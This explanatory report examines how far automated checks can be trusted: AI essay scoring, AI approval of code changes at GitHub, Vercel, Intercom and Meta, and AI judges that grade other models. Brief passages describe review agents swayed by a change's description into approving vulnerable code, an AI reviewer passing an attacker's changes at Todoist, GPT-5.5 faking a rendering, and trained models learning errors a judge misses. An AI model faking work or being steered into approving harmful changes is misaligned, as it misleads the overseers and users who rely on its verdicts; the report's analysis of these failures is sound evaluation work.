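Test scores are a different kind of certificate, because software usually produces the score itself. First, trained raters working for the testing company score a large set of answers against written criteria. The software then learns to predict those scores. Older programs measure features such as length, grammatical errors and range of vocabulary, and calculate how much weight to give each. Newer ones use language models that work on the text directly. For spoken answers, speech recognition typically produces a transcript, and the program also measures pronunciation, speed and pauses. If the speech recognition transcribes an accent poorly, the errors can lower the speaker's score.

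The company checks the program on answers it did not see during training. A common measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones and corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of scores ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

If the squared difference between the program's score and the human's averages 0.4, and would average 1.6 with the scores shuffled at random, kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.6, or 0.75. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Under an influential 2012 framework from researchers at the testing organization ETS, it should be at least 0.7. The program should also agree with a human almost as well as two humans agree with each other, and its average scores should stay close to human averages for each group of test takers.

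The human scores used to check an essay-grading program are themselves opinions. Two trained raters often give the same essay different scores, and a program that matched them perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes and prejudices. Agreement also doesn't establish that the program rewards what the raters reward. Good essays tend to be longer, so a program can do well on ordinary essays by giving a lot of weight to length. Les Perelman, a former writing director at MIT, worked with students on a program that generated meaningless essays, and commercial scoring software gave high marks to some of these essays, which a human rater would have recognized as nonsense within a sentence or two.

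One safeguard is to have a person read every essay and use the software's score as a check. ETS did this for years on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and had a second person read the essay when the two scores were too far apart. This costs much more than letting the software grade alone.

### A test score that universities accept

The Duolingo English Test relies much more on automation. Applicants take it at home in about an hour, and thousands of universities accept the result. The test adapts its questions to how well the applicant is doing, and software scores the answers, including the spoken and written ones. Human proctors, with help from software, review a recording of each session for signs of cheating before the score is certified.

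Duolingo publishes research on how consistent its scores are and how closely they correlate with scores on older tests. A university would also want to know whether the students it admits can follow lectures. It can compare scores with later grades, but only for the students it let in. An applicant who received a wrongly low score and went elsewhere does not appear in the data, so the university can find false acceptances more easily than false rejections.

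Unlike most certificates, Duolingo's lets universities see a sample of the applicant's writing and a video of the applicant speaking along with the score. An admissions officer who doubts the score can review both in a few minutes.

### The scoring fault in Massachusetts

Massachusetts tests children in its public schools every year, and its contractor, Cognia, uses AI to score essays. In the summer of 2025, a third-grade teacher in Lowell read her students' essays alongside their preliminary results and noticed that some scores made no sense. Her district told the state, which asked Cognia to investigate. Cognia found about 1,400 essays with wrong scores and rescored them. The state notified 145 districts that the errors had affected at least one of their students.

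The state had about 750,000 essays that year, so the fault gave fewer than one in 500 a wrong score. Ordinary quality statistics could miss an error this rare. A random sample of 1,000 essays would contain about two with wrong scores, which would hardly change the average agreement between the software and human raters.

People also gave about 10% of the AI-scored essays a second reading to look for discrepancies. If that sample was random, it should have included well over 100 of the faulty essays, yet a teacher, not the reviewers, raised the alarm. The right repair depends on why. Perhaps the sample missed the faulty batch, or the scores went wrong after the second reading, or reviewers saw the discrepancies and treated them as normal disagreement.

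The teacher had the essays and knew the children who had written them. A parent who saw only a low score would probably have believed it. Similarly, a business with one Delve report could not have known that hundreds of other firms had the same test results, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and each customer normally sees only its own supplier's. People found both problems by looking at material that most readers of a certificate never see.

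DeepDelver writes that many large companies ticked a box without opening the employer's SOC 2 report, but that others demanded proof, which could mean the penetration test report. The employer had no such report, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the missing work.

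## Can an AI reviewer be trusted to approve code?

Auditors who examine a software firm for a SOC 2 report often check how it approves changes to its code. Traditionally, a second programmer reviewed each change before it went into the product. Some firms now let an AI system give that approval for part of their code, so a change can reach customers that no person except its author has read.

### Comments, approvals and merges

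A programmer who wants to change shared code usually works on a separate copy and then opens a pull request, a proposal that shows every added and deleted line and describes what the change is for. Automated tests normally run on the proposal, and other people can review it. On GitHub, a site where millions of programmers keep their code, reviewers can comment without giving a verdict, approve the change as ready, or request changes that the author needs to make first.

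Merging is a separate step that adds the change to the shared code. Administrators can require one or more approvals before a change is merged. Under GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors can't approve their own pull requests. Someone who assigns a task to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can't approve the pull request that Copilot then opens. Administrators can also make an approval lapse if the author adds more code afterwards. Owners and administrators can still merge without any approval.

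A reviewer who approves a code change vouches for it, and both the person who merges it and the customers who later run the code rely on that approval. A comment commits the reviewer to much less. If an AI tool's approval counts, a flaw it misses can end up in the product, whereas a tool that only comments leaves the approval to a person.

### GitHub's change of policy

In 2025 GitHub promised that developers would "always own the merge button". GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* traces this principle to 2008, when the company introduced pull requests and, by its account, kept the merge button inactive until another developer had approved the code. GitHub held that the person who clicks "merge" is accountable for the code, even if a model wrote part of it. It thought that AI was good at spotting typos and familiar security mistakes, but that people had to decide how to structure a system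 and whether a feature should exist.

According to GitHub's *Using Copilot code review*, as it stood in August 2025, Copilot always left a comment, which did not count toward required approvals. Microsoft's training text *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* describes Copilot's role as advisory and leaves the final sign-off to people.

In September 2026 GitHub announced that Copilot's approval could count toward the required number of approvals. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but it has no formal effect unless administrators turn approvals on. They can turn them on for a whole company or for single repositories (shared stores of a project's code), and can limit Copilot to certain file paths, such as the documentation folder. The feature was still in public preview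 in October.

GitHub has arguably kept its promise, since a person can still merge the change. But the 2008 design required a second person, and in a repository that needs one approval, an author can now merge their own work with only Copilot's approval. The only person who answers for the change is then whoever wrote it or asked an AI to write it. GitHub still advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, even though Copilot's approval can replace one.

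Review by AI alone was common before this change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, published in May 2026, covers repositories that receive pull requests from both people and AI agents. Among pull requests with a recorded review, AI was the only reviewer for 53% of those from people and 58% of those from agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so these figures probably overstate how much code no second person saw. The pressure behind the trend comes from coding agents, which produce changes far faster than teams can review them, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*. Anthropic launched its own set of reviewing agents in November.

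### Vercel's trial

In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) give an unusually detailed account of a trial at Vercel, a web hosting company, that let AI approve code. The trial covered a repository that contains the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. It receives over 400 pull requests a week, and a person used to have to approve every one. Changes waited 29 hours on average to be merged. More than half of the approvals came without comment, so the company began to doubt that its reviews caught much.

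Vercel uses a language model, Google's Gemini, to label each pull request as high or low risk. The model receives the changed lines, the title and the description. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high risk. Styling, documentation, tests, tidying of existing code and features that are still switched off count as low risk. The model must quote lines from the change before labelling it, which is meant to ensure that the label is based on the code. Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always high risk, and changes to certain protected parts of the code always need human review.

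Vercel's system automatically approves changes it labels low-risk. Vercel calls this a review, but the system assigns the label by sorting changes by type and does not search them for bugs. An approval therefore means that a change belongs to a category that rarely causes serious harm, which is a weaker claim than saying the code is correct.

The company introduced the system in three phases:

1. The classifier labeled every pull request, but the labels had no effect. Staff spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions until the labels agreed well enough with their own judgment.
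2. The system posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could report mistakes.
3. Low-risk changes received automatic approval. High-risk changes still needed a person, and authors could request a human review of anything.

Vercel also decided in advance to end the trial if engineers undid more than 5.1% of changes (three times the normal rate), if they had to return the live site to an earlier version more than 7.2 times a week, or if the team turned against the system.

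Engineers merged 671 low-risk changes without human review and later reverted none of them. They reverted two of the other 513 low-risk changes, which people had reviewed. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Reviewers also had more time for high-risk changes. They got to large ones in 9 hours, down from 24.7, and raised security concerns in 27% of high-risk reviews, up from 6%. The risk labels may have prompted some of those concerns, but that would still be a benefit.

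The headline figure of 58% is hard to reconcile with these results. People reviewed 43% of the low-risk changes and were supposed to review all the high-risk ones, so fewer than 57% of all changes can have skipped human review during the trial. The 58% may come from later weeks or cover only low-risk changes.

One change in this period did cause an incident. It altered how the site redirects visitors. The classifier labeled it high risk, but a person reviewed, approved and merged it anyway. The human approval failed, and the classifier didn't identify the fault either. It only marked the change as needing care, and it gave the same label to more than 200 other changes. Phamous and colleagues give the classifier too much credit when they write that it caught the danger and the human let it through.

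### Problems with the comparison

Vercel's trial can't establish its conclusion that skipping review made no measurable difference, because engineers chose which of their own changes to have reviewed. Engineers are more likely to ask for a review when they are unsure about a change, so the reviewed group probably contained harder changes. If so, similar revert rates could mean that the reviews worked, lowering the revert rate of harder changes to that of easier ones. Habit may also have influenced the choice, since some teams like reviewing each other's work. Vercel could have settled the question by randomly choosing which low-risk changes to review.

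The difference between the groups also isn't evidence that skipping review is safer. There were only two reverts, and both would be in the reviewed group by chance about one time in five.

There is some evidence that the reviews were useful. Reviewers formally requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. At the same rate, they would have objected to about six of the 671 that went into the product unreviewed. The problems may have been small, and authors may have been good at judging which changes didn't need review. But such problems would not necessarily have led to reverts.

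A revert happens only when somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change. If an engineer fixes the fault with another change, the original still counts as a success. So does a change with a security weakness that nobody has found yet, and such weaknesses can stay hidden for years. At more than 400 pull requests a week, Vercel would have collected its 1,184 low-risk changes in about a month. That is long enough to notice a missing button, but probably too short to discover that a page leaks data under rare conditions.

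Security is also where the classifier's own error rate matters most. It labels 92% of security changes as high risk. The other 8%, or four out of every 50, are labeled low risk and are eligible for automatic approval. Some may be trivial, such as a corrected comment in a login file, and the protected paths should stop others, but this is still a false acceptance rate in the category Vercel most wants a person to see. The equivalent figure for data integrity is 7%.

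Vercel is reporting on itself, and it sells AI tools to developers. One co-author runs its compliance program, which the new system has to satisfy. In its favor, Vercel set its stopping rules before it began, published numbers that outsiders can check against each other, and compared low-risk changes with other low-risk changes.

The trial supports a narrower conclusion, that the classifier is good at finding changes that won't need reverting. At the normal revert rate of 1.7%, engineers would have reverted about 20 of the 1,184 low-risk changes, but they reverted only two. A firm could reasonably use this as a reason to stop requiring approval for styling and documentation changes, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can check whether code works.

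### Figures from Intercom, Meta and others

Intercom, which makes customer service software, has built a system closer to a real reviewer. *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a group of AI agents that each examine one aspect of a change, such as whether the code does what the description says or whether its logic is sound. The agents also trace how a change affects other parts of the code. In a test on old pull requests, the system objected to a one-line wording change. Staff assumed this was a mistake, then found that the new text contradicted a rule enforced elsewhere in the product. The system refuses to approve large changes, and engineers can always ask for a human reviewer.

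More than 19% of Intercom's pull requests now go through without a human reviewer. In a pilot of over 100 pull requests, the company reverted none. It also reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend code, against 5.39% of human-written ones. But this compares who wrote the code, so it is weak evidence about who should approve it. Intercom says that agents drive over 93% of its pull requests. If only about 19% get automatic approval, people must have approved roughly four out of five of the agents' changes, so the low revert rate mostly reflects code that AI wrote and humans approved. The few changes that people still write themselves may also be the difficult ones.

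Intercom points out that humans had approved every past product change that caused an outage. This shows that human review can fail, but if humans approve every change, any change that causes an outage will be one they approved.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Most AI-written changes have to pass fixed rules, a statistical model that predicts which changes will cause incidents, and a language model whose confidence rating that the change is safe must be at least 8 out of 10. The changes the system reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth of the production incident rate.

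These numbers are too large to be luck, but the comparison is less fair than Vercel's. Meta selected changes for being safe and compared them with all the rest, so it would expect fewer incidents among them even if the AI review added nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random and that engineers may fix some faults without recording an incident. Meta also keeps people in charge of its most sensitive code, so the system does not handle code that affects financial reporting or code that Meta publishes for others to use.

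Smaller firms report similar success. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, writes that AI approves over 60% of pull requests at the messaging company Customer.io, with no production incidents in 500 approvals. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, reports that human reviewers at the backup company Rewind agreed with about 99% of the AI approvals that they also reviewed. But the reviewers could see the AI's verdict, so this was not an independent check.

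Several of these firms require a person to merge changes. At Ona, which sells coding agents, AI can approve a change of under 1,000 lines if it avoids sensitive areas such as logins and databases, but a human always merges it. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, calls this the "trust anchor" and says it also satisfies the company's SOC 2 obligations. Ona doesn't let authors classify their own changes as low risk, which is sensible because they want their changes merged quickly. Rewind requires a human to merge anything that an agent wrote. If the person merging doesn't read the code, this step only records who merged it.

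An auditor may accept that arrangement. Vercel argues that compliance rules require a consistent, documented process for changes, not necessarily a human reviewer. Intercom consulted its auditor, Schellman, before expanding its system. A customer who reads in a SOC 2 report that a supplier approves all its code changes may therefore be relying on an AI's judgment without knowing it.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

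Revert rates depend on how many flaws the changes contained before review, so to measure the reviewer itself, researchers need changes they know are faulty. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started from real bug reports in open-source Python projects and traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it. They then had AI systems review 174 of these pull requests, more than a third from Django, a toolkit for building websites.

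The best systems found about a third of the known defects and nearly half of the severe ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8%, but 78% of its comments were useful, so a team that judged it by its comments would have thought it was doing well. Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI assist human reviewers and not decide what gets merged.

That recommendation is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that humans do better. Every defect in the test had already got into the project, so any people who reviewed the original change had missed it or let it pass. A reviewer that finds a third of the bugs other people missed would be valuable. The systems in the test used models such as GPT-5.2, which is now about a year old, so current reviewers may find considerably more. However, the researchers had removed bugs that a language model judged impossible to detect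 from the code, which made the test easier.

A reviewer that finds a third of the defects is useful for comments but weak as an approver. Suppose one change in ten contains a defect of this kind, and the AI approves whenever it finds nothing wrong. If it never objects to sound code, it approves all 90 sound changes out of every 100 and about 7 of the 10 faulty ones. Its approval therefore lowers the chance that a change is faulty only from 10% to about 7%.

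AI reviews also seem to help pull request authors less than human reviews do. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examines 3,109 pull requests from coding agents. Projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by humans. This doesn't show that the AI reviews were wrong, since projects may leave the changes they care least about to AI.

All these figures concern honest mistakes, not deliberate attempts to get a harmful change approved. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) found in *SEVRA-BENCH* that the description accompanying a change can sway review agents into approving vulnerable code. A low revert rate on colleagues' work doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

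Todoist, a to-do list app with more than 50 million users, had such an attack in November 2026. In *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits*, Faisal (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Amir Salihefendić, said its AI reviewer had treated the attacker's changes "like completely normal PRs". The attacker obtained the email addresses of roughly three million users. Salihefendić believes a junior developer would have raised the alarm. He may be right, though that is easy to say afterwards. The attacker had also stolen a credential, so the AI reviewer was not the only defense that failed.

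### When the flaw is in a widely used package

Most software includes packages, code that other people wrote and published for anyone to use. A booking site for dentists might use one package to read dates and another to handle logins, and those packages may use others. When the maintainers of the login package merge a flawed change and publish a new version, the flaw can spread to every product that installs that version.

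Each of those products usually gets the new version through its own pull request, which may change only the line with the version number. North considers this the best case for approval by AI alone, because the real review took place when the library's developers made the change. This is a good argument at Rewind, which writes and tests the library itself. With a public package, the earlier reviewer is a stranger, or possibly another AI system, and the one-line pull request contains none of the package's new code. Copilot does not review the files that list a project's packages, so a team that wants a new version reviewed has to arrange that separately.

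The dentist's patients are at the end of this trust chain. An ordinary bug may show them the wrong appointment time or stop them from logging in, and a security weakness may let an attacker read their records while everything looks normal to them. Flaws in common packages can affect many people. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, Silcock (2026) describes one week in October when serious flaws affected thousands of major sites. The affected software included PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, and LiteLLM, the package in which hackers had planted malware that spring. He does not say who or what approved the faulty code.

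Vercel and Intercom ran their trials mainly on products they operate themselves. Intercom takes 12 minutes to put a merged change into production, and if the change goes wrong, its engineers can restore the previous version for all customers at once. The maintainers of a package can only publish a corrected version, and the developers of each product that uses the package then have to install it and release their own update. Until they do, their users, most of whom have never heard of the package, keep running the flawed code.

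## How reliable is an AI system that grades other AI systems?

A firm that wants an AI code reviewer will probably look at how the underlying model scored on published tests, many of which are graded by another language model. An AI judge is a language model that grades the output or conduct of other models, and sometimes its own. Developers use AI judges because much of what they want to measure, such as whether medical advice is sound, has no answer key, and because one test can produce more answers than a team of experts could read.

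### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

Someone first writes a prompt, the instructions for the AI judge. It usually contains the question, the answer to be graded and a rubric that describes what earns each score. A rubric for medical advice might give a point for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and subtract two for recommending a drug that doesn't exist. Some prompts also include a correct answer for comparison. The judge then produces a verdict, often with a short explanation, and ordinary software adds up the results.

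*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on AI judges, describes some that score one answer at a time and others that pick the better of two answers or declare a tie. Scoring answers singly can miss small differences between two models. The scores may also shift when a newer model takes over as judge, so scores from different years may not be comparable. Comparing pairs partly avoids these problems, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 models to 4,950 for 100.

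An AI grader's scores can depend on details unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer 420 questions and grade one another's answers from 1 to 10. The model whose answer always came first in the prompt scored 0.39 points higher than it did when the order was random. The fixed order put only one model first, so part of the difference may be peculiar to that model, but shuffling the answers takes almost no effort.

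### Where the verdicts go

Developers use AI judges' verdicts to compare models, filter AI-written training data and supply training rewards, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field. A reward is a number that determines which of a model's answers training reinforces. If a judge gives high marks to a certain kind of wrong answer, the model will learn to produce more of them, and the judge's error rate will go up even though nobody has changed the judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) points out that some companies also use AI judges to decide which models are ready for release.

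The public mostly sees these verdicts in system cards, where developers describe how they tested a new model and what they found. A typical card contains several kinds of evidence, only some of it from AI judges.

| Claim in a system card | What usually does the marking | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a multiple-choice exam | An answer key | The key contains mistakes |
| Share of coding tasks completed | Automated tests | The tests miss a fault |
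| Share of harmful requests refused | An AI judge | The judge passes a harmful answer or fails a harmless one |
| Rate of deception in simulated work | An AI judge, often with people reading some transcripts | The judge misses a deception or mistakes confusion for one |
| Results of experts' attempts to get dangerous help | The experts | They have too little time |

You can't tell from a score alone which row it belongs in. OpenAI, for example, reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer. That score would be stronger evidence if a program had checked the finished files than if a language model had read a log of the session and concluded that the task looked done. The claims about harm and deception matter most to anyone deciding whether a model is safe, but a program can rarely check them.

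### Why a judge overrates weaker models

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how far a judge's marks depart from the truth. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions that 71 models had already answered. They treated the answers of each company's most accurate model as an answer key and marked the other models against it. Then they compared those marks with the marks from the real key.

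Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself and underrated those that were more accurate.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge is right too | 56 | 76 |
| Right, but the judge is wrong | 4 | 14 |
| Wrong, with the same wrong answer as the judge | 10 | 4 |
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 66 | 80 |

The judge marks an answer right whenever it matches the answer the judge would have given. The weaker model therefore gains 10 points for mistakes it shares with the judge and loses only 4 for questions it got right but the judge would have got wrong. The stronger model loses 14 points for such questions. The gap between the two models shrinks from its true size of 30 points to 14.

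If two models erred at random among three wrong options, they would pick the same one a third of the time, and the weaker model in the table would gain about 5 points instead of 10. In the real data, pairs of models agreed on average 60% of the time when both were wrong. The overlap was larger for models from the same developer and for pairs of more accurate models, so replacing an old judge with a better one from the same developer may not help as much as its accuracy suggests.

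On questions with only two options, a judge can even reverse the ranking of the models it grades. For example, a judge might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gets those 70 right and 10 more, while model B gets the same 70 right and 20 more. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they must have chosen the same option, so the judge marks the answer correct. It therefore gives A a score of 90 and B a score of 80, although B is the better model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal happens whenever every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does. They also found a milder version in real data. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were right, to mark the ten best models on a well-known exam, the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

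AI judges are usually advertised by their rate of agreement with human experts, which is less informative than it sounds. A judge that agrees with the experts on 95% of answers can overstate one model's score by up to 5 points and understate another's by up to 5. Without further evidence, its ranking of two models is reliable only if their true scores differ by more than 10 points, and the best models often differ by 1 or 2.

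Unlike most AI judges, the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment never read the answers it marked. A judge that reads a well-argued answer may recognize it as correct even if it would have answered differently itself, much as a student can follow a proof they couldn't have found. Some evidence suggests that reading the answers doesn't help enough. Guerra and colleagues asked six judges to rate short written answers known to be correct, and the judges gave them a 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73.3% of the time. When the prompt also contained the correct answer, that share rose to 97.5%, which suggests that the judges had mostly been limited by their own knowledge.

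### Do models favor their own work?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output higher than it deserves. In the test by Margalit and colleagues, most of the 12 models gave their own answers higher scores than the other models did, though several gave themselves similar or lower scores. The researchers had removed the models' names, but a model may still recognize its own style.

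Differences in strictness between judges can also produce this gap, so it doesn't cleanly measure favoritism. A judge that gives everyone high marks will score its own answers above what stricter judges would give them, even if it treats all answers alike. The same problem affects the test's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Models' true accuracy had a correlation of 0.904 with the scores they received from others, where 1 would be perfect, but only 0.538 with the scores they gave themselves. But each model's score from others averaged the marks of 11 judges, while its score for itself came from one. Differences in strictness would lower the second correlation even if no model favored itself. The advice to leave self-grades out of a ranking is sound whether or not models favor themselves.

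Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could increase it.

An AI system that prefers its own work is biased only if that work isn't better, and now it sometimes is. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper that compared AI-written reviews of unpublished research with reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge preferred the AI-written reviews in the large majority of cases. Former journal editors did too, which suggests that the judge's preference wasn't simply favoritism.

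Separating bias from good judgment therefore requires someone else to establish how good the work is. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models averaged 65% against the same standard, so a model that graded its own work too generously could have overlooked substantial faults. The standard is Epoch's own, and another employer might have set a lower one. Even so, a developer that lets a model decide whether its own report is finished risks accepting work that isn't good enough.

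### When the prompt includes other opinions

AI systems increasingly work in teams, and a judge that grades a team's answer may also read the discussion that led to it. Guerra and colleagues tested how reading the discussion affects the grade. A model answered a question, read six replies that seemed to come from other people, and answered again. The replies were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then graded the second answer twice, once without the six replies in the prompt and once with them.

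Judges graded the same answer differently when they could also read the replies to it. Some judges made the effect of the replies look larger than it was and others made it look smaller, so no single correction would suit every judge. The replies also changed the answers themselves, and wrong replies harmed them more than correct replies improved them. A researcher who let the judge read everything couldn't tell whether a score changed because the answer had become worse or because the judge had reacted to the discussion.

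Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by not telling the doctors who assess patients which treatment each patient received. Hiding the discussion from the judge works just as well when only the final answer matters. It can't work when the discussion itself is being graded, for example when a developer wants to know whether one agent talked another into breaking a rule. Guerra and colleagues recommend grading answers with and without the discussion visible, reporting each judge's grades separately and testing judges on answers of known quality.

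### Correcting a pass rate

Once researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its average. Suppose a judge passes 70% of a model's answers, and earlier checks showed that it passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The observed pass rate is a mixture:

0.70 = 0.95 × (share of right answers) + 0.30 × (share of wrong answers)

The two shares add up to 1, so

share of right answers = (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.40 / 0.65, or about 62%

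The top of the fraction subtracts the 30% of answers that the judge would pass even if every answer were wrong. The bottom is how much the pass rate would rise if every answer went from wrong to right. Out of 1,000 answers, about 615 are right, and the judge passes 585 of them. It also passes 115 of the 385 wrong ones, so nearly one in six of the 700 answers it passes is wrong. The formula estimates how good the model is overall, but it can't identify which passed answers are wrong, so it doesn't help a patient who has received one of the model's answers.

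According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the AI judge's verdicts as ground truth or rely on rules of thumb, such as asking the same question in several ways.

To measure the two rates, experts or a program that can test the answers must grade a random sample of answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. The answers should come from the model under test and cover the same kind of questions. A rate measured on another model can easily be wrong, because a judge is more likely to pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. If the judge passes 40% of this model's wrong answers instead of 30%, the model's true rate of correct answers is about 55%, not 62%. Kim and colleagues therefore advise checking each combination of judge and model separately. A developer that uses the judge to train a model would also need to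 check again afterwards, because the model may have learned to make the mistakes that the judge misses.

The sample also has to be large enough, and the usual difficulty is getting enough wrong answers. A random sample of 200 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time contains only about 10 wrong ones. Even if experts estimated the 30% from 50 wrong answers, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%, which would put the true rate anywhere from 68% down to 52%.

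The labels treated as ground truth sometimes come from another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that human experts scored only 15 of the 54 items in its test of code quality. A model that the researchers had tuned to match those experts labeled the other 39. A judge from the same family as that model could agree with its labels and still be wrong about the code.

Disagreement between two AI judges can reveal errors even when the correct verdicts are unknown. If the judges give different verdicts on the same answer, at least one of them is wrong, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) explains in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. With enough disagreements, one can prove that at least one judge falls below a chosen standard, though not which one. Agreement doesn't prove that the judges meet that standard, because both may have made the same mistakes.

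### How much expert work a judge can save

A more direct way to combine a judge with experts is prediction-powered inference. The judge grades every answer, experts regrade a random sample, and researchers subtract the average difference from the judge's overall result. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. In a sample of 200, it passes 140 and the experts pass 123, so its pass rate is 8.5 percentage points too high and the corrected estimate is 61.5%. This method removes the judge's bias on average, whatever the cause, but the estimate is only as precise as the measurement of that bias.

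The experts could also have ignored the judge and used only their own 200 grades. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, even the best method of this kind can at most halve the number of expert grades needed for a given precision. If experts alone would have to grade 400 answers, they would still have to grade at least 200 with the judge's help, however many answers the judge grades.

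The proof has two steps. First, even unlimited verdicts from the judge reduce the number of expert grades needed by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Second, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge also agrees with the truth on 90. In a favorable case, the judge fails all 10 wrong answers and also 10 right ones. Half of the answers it fails are therefore right, so its verdicts are a poor guide to the number of real mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.44, and the experts can save 44% of their work. A judge that failed a random tenth of the answers would still agree with the truth on 82% of them and report the right pass rate. But it would save the experts no work, because they couldn't know the pass rate was right without checking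 it themselves.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, or either safe or unsafe.
- The experts grade a random sample, and the method has to be correct on average for every model.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

The last condition makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as giving one. In that case, it describes the situation developers face with a new model, which may well be better than any judge they have.

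In practice the savings were usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues tried several judges on a general knowledge exam and one on a test of chatbot answers. The saving exceeded half only when leading models of the time graded a far weaker one, Llama 2 7B. It stayed below half when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, which was somewhat weaker. Savings rose slightly when a judge could express uncertainty instead of having to pass or fail each answer. These models are now old, but the theorem applies to new ones too because it concerns the difference in accuracy between judge and model.

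A judge that is clearly more accurate than the model can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four, and with a tenth as many mistakes it rises to 20. The way to get such a judge is to make judging easier than answering, for example by giving the judge the correct answer, as in the test where good ratings for correct answers rose from 73.3% to 97.5%. Tools can also help. The Decoder, a news site, describes a test of AI on freelance jobs in which GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, a picture that is supposed to come from a 3D model. A judge that only looked at the picture could easily have accepted it, and someone had to open the 3D file and inspect its geometry to detect the fake.

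Safety tests are especially hard for AI judges because good models rarely fail them. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer once in 1,000 times and the judge is right 99% of the time. The judge makes 10 mistakes for every unsafe answer, so using it can reduce the number of answers experts must read by at most half. If experts would otherwise read 10,000 random answers, of which about 10 would be unsafe, they would still have to read at least 5,000 to get the same precision.

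Instead of reading at random, experts can concentrate on the answers that the judge flags, which in this example might be 11 in every 1,000. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses a similar idea to check whether an updated model is worse than the old one. Experts grade only cases where the two models differ, and an AI judge suggests which to grade first. Every such case has some minimum chance of being checked by an expert, so a biased judge can waste the experts' time but can't invalidate the conclusion.

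That minimum chance is essential because if experts read only what the judge flags, they will never see the unsafe answers it misses, and their count of failures will be too low. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rankings based on human preferences. Researchers have to keep asking people even when the judge is very accurate, and could gradually stop only if it were perfect.

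## How do an attester's errors spread to those who rely on it?

Suppose 10,000 people apply to an attester, and 100 of them do not meet its condition. The attester misses 10% of these bad applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the good ones. It approves 9,702 good applicants and 10 bad ones, so only about one approval in 970 is wrong. Its refusals are much less reliable. It refuses 90 bad applicants and 198 good ones, so more than two-thirds of the people it refuses should have been approved.

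### Five relying parties, ten attempts

Five organizations, perhaps a landlord, an employer and three lenders, now accept every approval without checking it. Each accepts the same 10 bad applicants, so the attester's 10 mistakes lead to 50 false acceptances.

Five separate checks would produce the same total. If all 10,000 people applied to all five organizations, and each ran its own check with the same error rates, each would still accept about 10 bad applicants, but these would mostly be different people at each organization.

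| | One check, five relying parties | Five separate checks |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances in total | 50 | about 50 |
| Bad applicants accepted at least once | 10 | about 41 |
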